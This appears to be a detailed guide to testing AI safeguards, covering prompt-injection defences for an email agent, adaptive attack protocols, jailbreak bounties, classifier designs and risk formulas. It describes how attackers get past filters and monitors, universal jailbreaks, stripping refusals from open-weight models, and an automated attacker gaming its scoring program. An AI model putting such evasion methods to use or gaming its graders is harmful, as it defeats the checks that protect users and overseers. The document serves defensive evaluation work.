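| Success per attempt | Under 1% in the first phase | 0% to 44%, depending on model and defence | Not the main measure |
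| Success per team or scenario | 17% to 60% of teams on the hardest level with GPT-4o-mini | All 29 shared scenarios | 69% of the shared scenarios |

A defence can stop 99% of attempts and still lose to most people who make several hundred. The contest run by Nasr and colleagues shows this within a single study. Against MELON, between 0.0% and 2.4% of submissions succeeded, depending on the model, and yet participants got past it. (The contest's rates per submission also required the agent to finish the user's own task, which makes them slightly stricter than the search results.)

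A third contest had the same pattern. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports that 464 people made 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648, or about 3%, succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none of the 13 models withstood every attack.

Success rates per attempt also depend on how people spend their time. In one challenge in the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, 28.8% of submissions succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 43.7% after the researchers added spotlighting. Spotlighting itself probably didn't make the agent easier to fool. Participants may have resubmitted successful attacks with small changes, since shorter texts earned more points. Abdelnabi and colleagues had the same concern, so they also counted the share of teams that eventually succeeded.

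Which measure is useful to the accounting firm depends on how many times the attacker can try. If a phisher can make only ten attempts before the firm notices, defensive layers that cut the success rate per attempt from 5% to 0.5% are very valuable. If the phisher can rehearse a thousand times on a copy of the agent, the same layers mainly slow the attacker down.

### How many attempts to allow

Nasr and colleagues' argument for ample computing power also applies to the number of attempts, since an attack that fails ten times may succeed if the tester keeps trying. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in simulated coding tasks, where the attack success rate was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred.

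*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* makes the case for a fixed budget.

 In this study from 2026, every attack method of the same type gets the same number of queries, because queries cost money and repeated suspicious ones may get the attacker caught. Equal budgets also make comparisons fair. If one defence faced 50 attempts and another faced 5,000, the difference in their success rates may have nothing to do with the defences. A test that reports only whether a defence eventually fell would also hide that one took an attacker ten minutes and another a month. (The wider dispute over which attackers are realistic applies here too.)

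Nasr and colleagues capped their search for successful attacks at 800 queries per scenario, and it usually made little progress after the first 100 to 200. In the scenarios where it succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence. Most companies can afford a few hundred queries per target, which would have revealed most of the failures in that study. Nasr and colleagues also suspect that several independent runs would work better than one long run, because results vary a lot between runs.

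An attacker's skill matters as much as the number of attempts. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that fixed attacks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. By autumn 2026, attacks collected in a public contest succeeded less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, then built a stronger attacker, in which teams of agents search for an injection together and share notes. It could reliably make even the more resistant models follow instructions in untrusted text, and every model tested resisted less as the attacker became more capable.

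This study differs from a test of a deployed filter in two ways. The attacker's goal was a random harmless action, so a model that would have refused to do something dangerous could still fail the test. The researchers also switched off the Gemini models' usual protections. The result of an adaptive test goes out of date when better attacking models appear, even if the defence stays the same, so a tester should record which model ran the attack and when.

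### Defences that held up

Some defences have done well in adaptive tests since the study by Nasr and colleagues, and the most promising do not rely on a model to recognise the attack. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model over hundreds of rounds. Across nine configurations and more than 20,000 attacks, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. No secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks when ordinary program code checked each answer before the user saw it.

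Code can do this job well because the operator knows which secrets to look for. Nobody can write down in advance what every phishing email will look like, so the same approach can't replace the filter, but it can limit the damage when the filter is wrong. The accounting firm could have a program search every draft reply for client tax numbers and hold any draft that contains one. Its testers should then try to make the agent write the numbers in a form that the program misses.

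Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks an agent's every action against a set of rules outside the model. Progent reduced the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written to get around it succeeded 2.6% of the time. The researchers warn that this result is weak evidence, since they used one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and one hand-written attack. They also note that such systems are generally better at blocking forbidden actions than at preventing information leaks.

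Nasr and colleagues left out another group of defences, in which the agent plans its actions before reading any untrusted text. In most of their scenarios, an injection can't succeed against such an agent because the plan is already complete, but the agent can do fewer kinds of work. The accounting firm's agent has to read an email before deciding what to do with it, so this design would work for only part of its job.

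Two defences that do try to recognise attacks also held up, but only in tests by their own developers. *MINE* (2026) removes suspicious passages from a document before the model uses it. Its developers designed an attack with full knowledge of the method and report that MINE was the only defence that remained usable. Some of the others let the attack through. MELON and one other stopped most attacks, but the model could no longer answer most questions correctly. The attack had a single design, so the test is better evidence about attackers who know the defence than about attackers who keep revising their attack.

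In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) tested a jailbreak defence against which attacks had a reported success rate of 0% in some settings. With an attack adapted to the defence, they raised the rate to an average of 46.2% and a maximum of 53.4%. They then built a replacement and attacked it with full access to the model and the defence. The best attack succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation. Reporting the extra computation makes the result more useful than the success rate alone. But other researchers have yet to attack the replacement, and independent attackers often find weaknesses that a defence's developers missed.

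### A protocol for the adaptive test

In the accounting firm's threat model, an adaptive attacker gets 1,000 rehearsals and 20 live emails. The firm can test this on a copy of its agent with invented client records. It starts with ten phishing emails that the agent currently blocks, and the attacker gets 100 rehearsals for each. The attacker may add or change text but must keep the email's link and request. The firm tests separately whether an email containing injected instructions can make the agent copy an invented client record into a draft.

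Testers should first run the attack on the agent without its added defences. If the attack fails there too, it can't show whether the defences work. *RAISED* (2026) tried an existing adaptive attack on its defence, but for most combinations of model and defence the attack never came close enough to success to be informative. The paper did not claim this as evidence that the defence was strong. Kurakin and colleagues similarly found that Siren, which they describe as the only adaptive attacker whose code other researchers can rerun, rarely succeeded even on older models.

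The firm then gives the testers the system prompt, the domain-matching rule and a description of every added classifier. The threat model already assumes that the attacker knows the prompt, and testers who have to guess will use up their attempts on finding out what a real attacker might learn elsewhere. To measure how much secrecy helps, the firm can give the same task to a second group that knows nothing about the defence. Developers should also attack their own defence, because they often know where it is weakest.

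Feedback has to match the threat model, so the testers see the model's answers in rehearsal but only visits to the page in the live stage. In the live stage, they send their best 20 rehearsal emails to the complete system. An attack that worked in rehearsal may fail at this point because the complete system may include classifiers that the attacker couldn't rent.

Both people and a search program should take part. The search can be run several times from scratch, with all 1,000 rehearsals available each time. Two or three people with a day each will make far fewer attempts but may find attacks that the program doesn't. A small company can't organise a contest with hundreds of participants, so if no attack succeeds, it should treat this as weaker evidence of security than the same result from the LLMail-Inject contest. It can also use human-written attacks from that contest, published by Abdelnabi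 and colleagues, as a fixed test.

Somebody must check each apparent success by hand, because automated attackers sometimes learn to fool the scoring program without achieving the goal. Nasr and colleagues describe a case in which the attacking model got high scores by repeating a phrase until the target model echoed it. In the firm's test, the checker should also read the email as an employee would. If the added text is visible and strange, the attack has broken one of the constraints in the threat model, even though it got past the agent.

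The results should show how the attack success rate changes with effort. Suppose the search gets one of the ten emails past the agent on the first attempt, three within ten attempts and six within 100. The firm would report success rates of 10%, 30% and 60%. It shouldn't report only the average number of attempts before a success, because that average leaves out the four emails that never passed. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolkit for testing models, records queries, time and computation, and separates the effort of finding an attack from the effort of using it. The firm would likewise count rehearsals separately from live emails, and would also record the hours people spent.

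Finally, the firm keeps the successful emails and reruns them whenever it changes the model or the prompt. It also reruns its legitimate emails to check whether the change causes more false alarms. If an old attack still works, the change didn't fix the problem. If all of them fail, the firm has only passed a fixed test, so the testers need to start revising the emails again.

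## Testing safety filters against misuse

When the attacker is the model's own user, there is nobody else to deceive, so a jailbreak can look as strange as the attacker likes. But the attacker needs a usable answer, and jailbreaks often make the model's answers worse. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this effect at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions right, but only 32.3% and 49% under two jailbreaks. A tester who counts every answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack will therefore overstate the danger. It is better to grade each answer against what the same model writes without its safeguards.

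The developer also has more defences available than the operator of an email filter does. The developer can ban a user's account, log every attempt and study the ones that failed. A test that lets people fail thousands of times without penalty leaves these defences out.

Logs and bans make one reliable method worth far more than one lucky answer. Suppose a harmful project needs 60 answers and the filter stops 99% of attempts. A user who relies on luck will need about 6,000 attempts, which should stand out in the logs. A user with a universal jailbreak, a method that works on many different requests, needs little more than 60. (If a harm takes only one or two answers, luck may be enough.)

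Researchers define a "universal" jailbreak differently. Cunningham and colleagues gave testers eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and looked for a method that got the model to answer all eight with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) requires a method that anyone can apply to any question and that gives the same response as unrestricted access. Testers could find a universal jailbreak under the first definition but not the second, so a claim that they found none is hard to interpret without knowing which definition they used.

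### Four classes of misuser

The people who misuse a model differ in two kinds of expertise, skill at getting past safeguards and knowledge of the harmful subject. Someone can be excellent at jailbreaks and know no biology. A test has to supply whatever the assumed misuser would have:

| Misuser | Expertise | Time | Accounts | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious user | None; asks directly and rephrases after a refusal | Up to an hour | One | None |
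| Novice with published methods | None of either kind; copies methods that others post or sell | Several weeks | A few, to replace banned ones | Up to $30,000 |
| Skilled, persistent individual | A record of breaking safeguards, but little knowledge of the subject | 100 hours or more | A steady supply | Prizes or pay, and automated tools |
| Well-resourced group | Jailbreak specialists and subject experts together | Months | Many, including attempts to get vetted access | Staff, computing and purchased methods |

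The novice's budget comes from Clymer and colleagues, who define a novice as someone with little or no experience in the subject and less than $30,000 to spend. They count a misuse attempt only if it lasts more than two weeks. The other figures are assumptions that a developer would adjust to its own case.

A fixed set of harmful requests, some of them reworded, is enough to simulate the curious user. To simulate the novice, testers need a collection of published jailbreaks, which they have to keep updating because novices use newly posted ones. Only the kind of adaptive test described in the previous section can represent the skilled individual. The well-resourced group is the hardest to imitate because its subject experts can spot a wrong answer and ask again. Few developers employ enough such experts, which is one reason to bring in a government institute.

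### The five-step process

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, gives developers a procedure for testing safeguards against misuse:

1. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve, against whom, and under what assumptions. For example, a policy that forbids users to carry out cyber attacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent them from using the model for this.
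2. It lists the safeguards. System safeguards stop people with access from getting harmful output, access safeguards keep misusers out, and maintenance safeguards keep both working as attacks change.
3. It collects evidence that the safeguards work, from red teaming (in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses), fixed test sets and automated attacks. Outsiders should produce some of this evidence or review it.
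4. It plans regular retests, because a safeguard that holds at release may fail when somebody discovers a new jailbreak.
5. It decides whether the evidence and the plan together meet the requirement, and ideally shows its reasoning to outsiders.

The second step is useful because a classifier is only one part of the defence. A developer might have an excellent classifier but let a banned user open a new account within minutes, and testing the classifier alone would not reveal this.

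The process doesn't determine how much evidence is enough. If testers need 20 hours to break a safeguard, the developer still has to decide whether 20 hours would stop the people it worries about. The AI Security Institute's May 2025 post *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* addresses this problem and presents the example safety case, which the Institute wrote with Clymer and other researchers.

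### From testers' hours to an estimate of risk

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds. In the first, the developer argues that the model isn't capable of giving dangerous help. Once the model is capable, the developer has to make the second kind of case, that its safeguards prevent the misuse. Clymer and colleagues present a case of the second kind for a hypothetical developer.

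Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents one route to large-scale harm. Testers then try to get the model to fulfil them, in any order and with any wording. Each tester's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent. The developer combines these curves and extrapolates them to longer efforts.

A separate test covers account bans, because testers who keep losing their accounts would spend little time on the classifiers. In the main test, testers keep their accounts, but the system shows a notice when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. Another team tries to get past the identity checks to determine how large the penalty should be, and experts estimate the effect of methods that would be illegal to try.

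The developer then converts hours into risk. For each scenario, the expected damage per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a success, p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the misuser spends time t on it, and f(t) describes how long misusers are willing to spend. Safeguards change p(t) by making the same progress take longer:

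p_with(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests, Q is the number a misuser would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the time that evading the safeguards takes for those requests, which is what the testers measured. The added risk, or uplift, is the damage expected with the guarded assistant minus the damage expected if nobody had released it. (The paper's formula for the world without an assistant contains the success curve of the unguarded one. This must be a slip, since the paper defines a separate curve for that case.)

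Suppose that 20 people a year attempt something terrible, and that anyone who finishes the work has a 10% chance of success. With an unguarded assistant the work takes 60 requests at two a day, or 30 days, and the safeguards add 45 days. All the figures below are invented:

| Scenario | Days needed | People who persist that long | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 100 | 5% | 0.10 |
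| Assistant without safeguards | 30 | 40% | 0.80 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 75 | 10% | 0.20 |
| Assistant with safeguards, after somebody shares a universal jailbreak | 31 | 39% | 0.78 |

In this example, the assistant adds 0.7 successes a year without safeguards and 0.1 with them. But if 20% of people, rather than 10%, would persist for 75 days, the assistant with safeguards adds 0.3, even though the testers' hours haven't changed. Nobody has good data on how long would-be mass murderers persist, so the estimate relies on a survey of experts for the input it is most sensitive to.

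The last row of the table shows another weakness. The model treats attempts as independent and assumes that each misuser must work out how to evade the safeguards alone. One shared jailbreak makes evasion easier for everyone at once. It might also attract people who would not otherwise have tried, whereas the model keeps the number of attempts fixed. Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the calculation, "some of which are false", and argue that a developer can choose cautious values. They also warn that too much caution would raise false alarms and burden companies needlessly.

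To cover sudden failures, the developer promises to keep testing after release and to fix the safeguards, or restrict access, within a month of learning that the risk is rising towards its limit. In a simulation with example figures, the risk took three months to pass the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a month was fast enough. This works only for harms that take a misuser months of work, and Clymer and colleagues leave faster harms as an open problem. They also assume that the assistant adds serious risk only by helping novices, so the case needs separate evidence that the assistant wouldn't give dangerous help to a well-resourced group.

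### What expert hours measure

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) has the best-known figures for expert effort. It compares two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. On the earlier system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a universal jailbreak, which succeeded 98% of the time. On the later one, this took more than seven hours, and the jailbreak succeeded 89% of the time. The Institute describes this as a 40-fold increase in effort.

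The increase from 10 minutes to seven hours partly reflects the lack of a published method for attacking the later system. The 10-minute attack used a vulnerability that was already public, so the figure leaves out the time somebody else had spent discovering it. The seven-hour attack was new. If the expert had published it, the next person might have needed only 10 minutes on the later system too. The lack of a published method still helps, because it stops the novice in the table above, but only until somebody publishes one.

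Two systems are also too few to establish a trend. The AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and basic, widely available ones still worked on some recent systems. Developers put stronger safeguards on biology than on most other subjects, and jailbreaks for other harmful requests were often much easier to find. Even within a category, models answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak, so the test for the curious user is worth running even on a well-defended system. The Institute has since published results on many newer models, but its list of posts includes no second edition of the report.

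### Anthropic's classifiers

Before the later of those two tests, several companies had added further layers of defence, including one from Anthropic that the Institute mentions. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained two filters on synthetic examples generated from a constitution, a written description of permitted and harmful content. One filter checked the user's request, and the other checked the answer as the model wrote it. Red teamers attacked the filters for thousands of hours. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the 2025 system refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to computing costs, which made it hard to use widely.

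The answer filter also judged each answer without seeing the request, so it could miss a harmful answer that looked harmless on its own. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two filters with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. This took 50% more compute, so they next added a classifier that needed less compute to screen every exchange and pass on only the suspicious ones.

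In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model already computes as it writes. The probe adds almost no computation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The final decision on those exchanges uses both scores. This works well because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, while two ordinary classifiers more often miss the same attacks.

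Cunningham and colleagues had red teamers attack all four designs and offered bounties for success. They called a jailbreak high-risk if it answered more than five of the eight questions in enough detail. Computing cost is relative to the first design:

| Design | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Of these, universal | Real traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100% |
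| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The universal jailbreaks against the first design took testers an average of 27 hours to find, by their own account, and the one against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design and found only one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours.

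The cost savings are clear, but it is uncertain whether the last step improved security. If the final design were only as strong as the two-stage version before it, testers would find an average of 1.7 high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, and they would find one or none about half the time. Even with the first design, they would find one or none in that many attempts about 12% of the time. These estimates treat attempts as independent, but in practice one person makes thousands of similar attempts, which weakens the evidence further. The four designs also guarded different models, and the questions and bounties changed over time.

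The zero for the two-stage design covers only the bounty programme. Experts working outside it did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. Without them, Anthropic would have had a clean result for a system that a more capable attacker could break. (The British and American government institutes and the research organisation FAR.AI also tested versions of the system.)

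The 1,736 hours estimated by Cunningham and colleagues are not comparable with the seven hours an expert at the Institute spent. Testers made an average of 114 attempts per hour against the final design, or one every 32 seconds, so they probably used scripts for many of them. The estimate also comes from server logs divided into five-minute blocks, a method that can miss time spent planning between attempts.

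Most of the fall in the refusal rate since 2025, from 0.38% to 0.05%, did not come from the new design. Anthropic's more recent version of the old design refused only 0.073% of queries, and the two intermediate designs refused fewer than the final one. The rate counts all refused queries, including harmful ones, so the share of harmless queries refused is lower. However, the probe wrongly flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did, so biologists may be refused far more often than the average of 1 in 2,000 queries.

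### Different safeguards for different users

A developer can reduce that drawback by first checking who the user is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic relaxes some of these safeguards in Mythos 5.1 and gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted.

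Anthropic sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, each assuming a different kind of misuser. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known weapon. It reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if it can replace a world-leading specialist for a well-resourced team developing a new weapon. Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1 and judges, with some uncertainty, that it falls short of CB-2. To guard against CB-1 misusers, Anthropic relies on real-time classifiers, access controls, a bug bounty, rapid responses to new jailbreaks and protection against theft of the weights. It also restricts some advanced biology research as a precaution.

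Anthropic's own tests suggest that how useful a model's answers are without safeguards depends partly on the misuser's expertise. Red teamers found that the model made errors, such as quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more, and that users who knew how to challenge it caught more of them. A novice with a perfect jailbreak would still receive these errors. However, the model can also narrow the gap between users of differing expertise. In an exercise on protecting crops from an engineered disease, five biologists each worked with an expert in using language models. On every measure, the best team without a plant specialist outscored one of the two teams that had one. Five teams are too few for firm conclusions, but a developer whose definition of a novice attacker is two years old should check whether it still holds.

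Each configuration needs its own test. For Fable 5.1, testers should mainly check whether a member of the public can get past the classifiers. Anthropic reports no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, though less severe ones may exist, and admits that the classifiers still block some harmless work. Mythos 5.1 relies more on vetting, which tests of Fable's classifiers don't cover, so testers should try to pass as a legitimate laboratory or take over the account of a real one.

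The model's own judgment is a poor substitute for vetting. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more willing than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't check. Mythos 5.1 also handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's website, where the system prompt contains safety instructions. A company that rents the model and writes its own system prompt, as the accounting firm does, can't assume it gets the same protection.

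OpenAI has taken a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. Restricting access to a tool protects less if outsiders can build an equivalent themselves. The AI Security Institute has tested whether coding agents can re-create biological AI tools from published papers, partly to find out how well such restrictions work.

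### Whether hired testers predict real attackers

Hired testers usually work for a prize, under rules the developer sets. Real attackers can trade methods, buy them, or have an AI system search for them. A safeguard that takes a tester 30 hours to bypass might take a real attacker a few minutes and a web search.

Good evidence supports this objection. The Institute's 10-minute attack relied on someone else's work, and automated tools helped experts break a classifier system that had withstood the bounty hunters. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a program does the searching, human hours are no longer a good measure of the effort.

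Other differences make testers faster than most misusers. Developers hire skilled testers, and the Institute expects a novice to take far longer than its expert to develop a similar attack. The testers in the example safety case may also start with the easiest requests, and they receive a score for every answer they submit. A real novice gets no score and may spend weeks following a wrong answer. These advantages may make a tester several times faster than a novice working alone, but they don't cancel out the effect of sharing, because a shared method can reduce the novice's work from weeks to minutes.

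Clymer and colleagues respond to the objection by accounting for sharing in the test. Their testers may search the internet, use other AI models and buy jailbreaks on black markets, and they keep testing after release. The developer also pays for reported jailbreaks, buys them on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay, and updates its models every 24 hours to counter known jailbreaks. The more widely a jailbreak spreads, the sooner the developer is likely to obtain it.

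A shared jailbreak may not be much use if the developer patches it quickly. The invented project above needs 60 answers at two a day, so a jailbreak fixed after three days would supply only six. But a misuser who expects a patch has every reason to ask all 60 questions on the first day, although they may not yet know which questions will matter later. Developers could limit this by capping how many sensitive requests an account can make in a day. For every jailbreak, testers could measure how long it took to find, how long another person needs to reuse it, and how long the developer takes to stop it.

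Patching also can't stop a small group that finds a method and keeps it secret. But that group has to search without help from anyone else's work, so the hours skilled testers spend are a better guide to the group's effort than to a novice's. Hours are also useful for comparing two versions of a safeguard, if equally skilled people attack both with the same tools.

The replies based on patching don't work for a model with public weights. Anyone who runs such a model can switch off the added classifiers and cheaply remove its trained refusals, and the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. Developers can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so that a jailbreak has less to extract. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that this worked well for protein models, but that further training might undo it.

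## Scoring the tests

Recall and the false positive rate have to be reported together. In Litvak's benchmark, DeepSeek v3.2 with the strictest prompt blocked 99.8% of the phishing emails but also 89.7% of the legitimate ones, which makes that setup unusable as an email filter.

### The base rate

The two rates don't show how much of the blocked mail is really phishing. That also depends on the base rate, the share of incoming mail that is phishing. The table takes GPT-4o-mini with the domain-matching prompt (93.7% recall, 3.8% false positives) and gives it 10,000 emails at three base rates:

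| Phishing in incoming mail | Phishing blocked | Legitimate mail blocked | Phishing among blocked mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4,685 | 190 | 96% |
| 1 in 100 | 94 | 376 | 20% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 380 | 2% |

The filter is equally accurate in all three rows, but an employee who looked through the blocked mail would find about four legitimate emails for each phishing email at a base rate of 1 in 100, and about forty at 1 in 1,000. Employees who keep finding legitimate emails, such as invoices, in quarantine will probably start releasing everything.

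Litvak lists his test set's even split between phishing and legitimate emails as a limitation and suggests larger sets in which 95% or 99% of the emails are legitimate. They would need to be larger because 2,000 emails with 1% phishing would include only 20 attacks, far too few to measure recall. The accounting firm can keep a balanced test and redo the arithmetic with its own base rate of phishing. It should calculate that rate only from the mail that reaches the agent, since its email provider will already have removed some of the phishing.

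A low base rate also requires many more legitimate test emails. If 1 email in 1,000 is phishing, half of the blocked mail will be legitimate even with a false positive rate of 0.09%. At that rate, a filter would wrongly block less than one email on average in Litvak's set of 1,000 legitimate emails, so a set that size can't show whether a filter is good enough.

### Combining the two rates

Litvak's simplest combined score is recall minus the false positive rate, which treats a point of one as worth a point of the other. He also proposes a score called Safetility, which penalises false positives much more heavily once they pass a threshold:

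Safetility = recall² / (1 + (false positive rate / 0.10)⁵)

For GPT-4o-mini with the domain-matching prompt, recall squared is 0.878. The false positive rate is 0.38 times the threshold, and 0.38 to the fifth power is 0.008, so the score is 0.878 / 1.008, or 87%. The false positives lower the score by less than one percentage point.

The score depends heavily on the mix of legitimate mail. Suppose 20% of the firm's legitimate emails link to a domain other than the sender's, and the agent blocks 72% of those, as it did in Litvak's extra test. The false positive rate rises to 0.8 × 3.8% + 0.2 × 72%, or about 17%. That is 1.74 times the threshold, so the denominator becomes about 17 and Safetility falls to 5%, even though recall is unchanged.

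A steep penalty makes sense for an email agent, but the threshold is a judgment about how many false alarms people will tolerate, and it can decide which filter scores highest. With the threshold at 10%, Grok 4.1 has the highest score in the benchmark, 91%, with 96.7% recall and 5.0% false positives. GPT-5.2 scores 87%, with 93.4% recall and 2.0% false positives. At a 5% threshold, Grok would fall to 47% and GPT-5.2 would score 86%. Litvak tells organisations to choose their own threshold, so anyone who quotes a Safetility score should state the threshold they used.

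Litvak gives no similar advice about the exponent. With an exponent of 2, the filter that blocks 17% of legitimate mail would score 22% instead of 5%. He also writes that only 4 of his 110 configurations remain attractive to deploy, apparently applying a second cut-off at 85%, which four of them exceed. At least two more score between 78% and 80%, and nothing in the formula makes them unusable.

Safetility also doesn't account for the base rate, but a calculation in money can. For example, a firm might lose $200 for each phishing email the agent misses and $5 in time for each legitimate email it blocks. If 1 email in 100 is phishing, 10,000 emails cost the firm about $3,100 with the filter and $20,000 without it. If 1 in 1,000 is phishing, they cost about $2,020 with the filter and $2,000 without it, so the firm is slightly better off without the filter. Safetility is 87% in both cases. These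 prices are invented, but a company can discuss prices more easily than it can discuss the right value for an exponent.

### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

GPT-4o-mini let through 23.3% of infrastructure phishing even with the prompt that warned about it. The firm's threat model allows the rule-aware attacker ten emails, so by the formula, the chance that at least one gets past the agent is 1 − 0.767¹⁰, or about 93%.

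Attempts are rarely independent, though. A bypass rate of 23.3% could mean that every email has a 23.3% chance of passing each time the phisher sends it, or that 23.3% of emails always pass and the rest never do. In the second case, resending a blocked email nine times achieves nothing. Litvak's results look more like the second case, since nine of the ten emails he retested on GPT-4o-mini passed again. A phisher does better to write ten different emails, but even these will resemble one another if they share a domain and a story.

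Developers' results on prompt injection show how inaccurate the formula can be. The first two rows below come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the others come from two system cards, the documents in which Anthropic reports its tests of each new model. The last two rows are for models that reason before they act, tested without added safeguards.

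| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, same benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, web browsing | 31.5% | 10 | 98% | 62.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, operating a computer's screen | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% |

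In the last row, the clearest case, the attacker made 200 attempts against Opus 5 on each of 14 scenarios, 2,800 in all, and about 15 succeeded. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, the successes would have been spread over about nine scenarios. Instead, they all came from one, and the attacker failed every attempt on the other 13.

The formula can also give too low an estimate. It assumes that p never changes, but an adaptive attacker learns from failures, so later attempts are more likely to succeed. Testers should therefore let the attacker make all k attempts and count how many targets it succeeds against, rather than estimate that number from the success rate for one attempt.

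### How developers report repeated attempts

Anthropic used to publish attack success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. According to its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, it retired the benchmark because Claude models were at or near the best possible score, so the results no longer distinguished between models. The replacement reports 1, 10 and 15 attempts. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. The attacks come from a fixed set of 1,130 that people wrote in an earlier contest, so each extra attempt apparently uses another existing attack rather than a revision of one that failed.

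For coding and screen-operating tasks, Anthropic's May 2026 card for Opus 4.8 reported attack success rates after 1 attempt and after 200. The July card instead reports the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. This format is better because readers can see when the successes come from only a few scenarios.

Other companies disclose less. A VentureBeat comparison found that OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, based on known attacks, and that Google published no prompt-injection evaluation for Gemini 3. OpenAI has since reported average attack success rates for GPT-5.6 on indirect tests, in which the malicious text is in material the model reads. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, the rates were 3.77% for the Sol version, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Luna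 looks the safest in these results, but in Anthropic's it was the easiest of the three to attack, with 43.9% success within 15 attempts, compared with 30.4% for Terra and 20.0% for Sol. A buyer who read only one company's results could easily choose the wrong version. The two companies used different attacks, so the number of attempts may not explain the reversal.

iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan now publishes its own comparison, which also measures how often attackers succeed within 15 attacks. The rates range from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia.

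A success rate also applies only to the setting of the test. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment, but when it operated a computer through its screen, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200. The accounting firm's agent reads email, so the firm can't learn much from either result.

### How far to trust a percentage

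Every rate from a test is an estimate, and the fewer the emails, the wider the range of true rates that could have produced it. Litvak uses Wilson score intervals. For an observed rate r in n trials, the 95% interval is

[ r + z²/2n ± z √( r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For GPT-4o-mini's 30.1% recall on the 73 infrastructure emails, the formula gives a range from 21% to 41%, hence the margin of 10 to 12 points. The model's overall recall, measured on 1,000 emails, has a range of only 92% to 95%. The Wilson interval avoids a flaw in the simpler textbook interval, r ± z √(r(1 − r)/n), which has no width when r is zero and so would imply that a filter with no failures in ten tests is certainly perfect.

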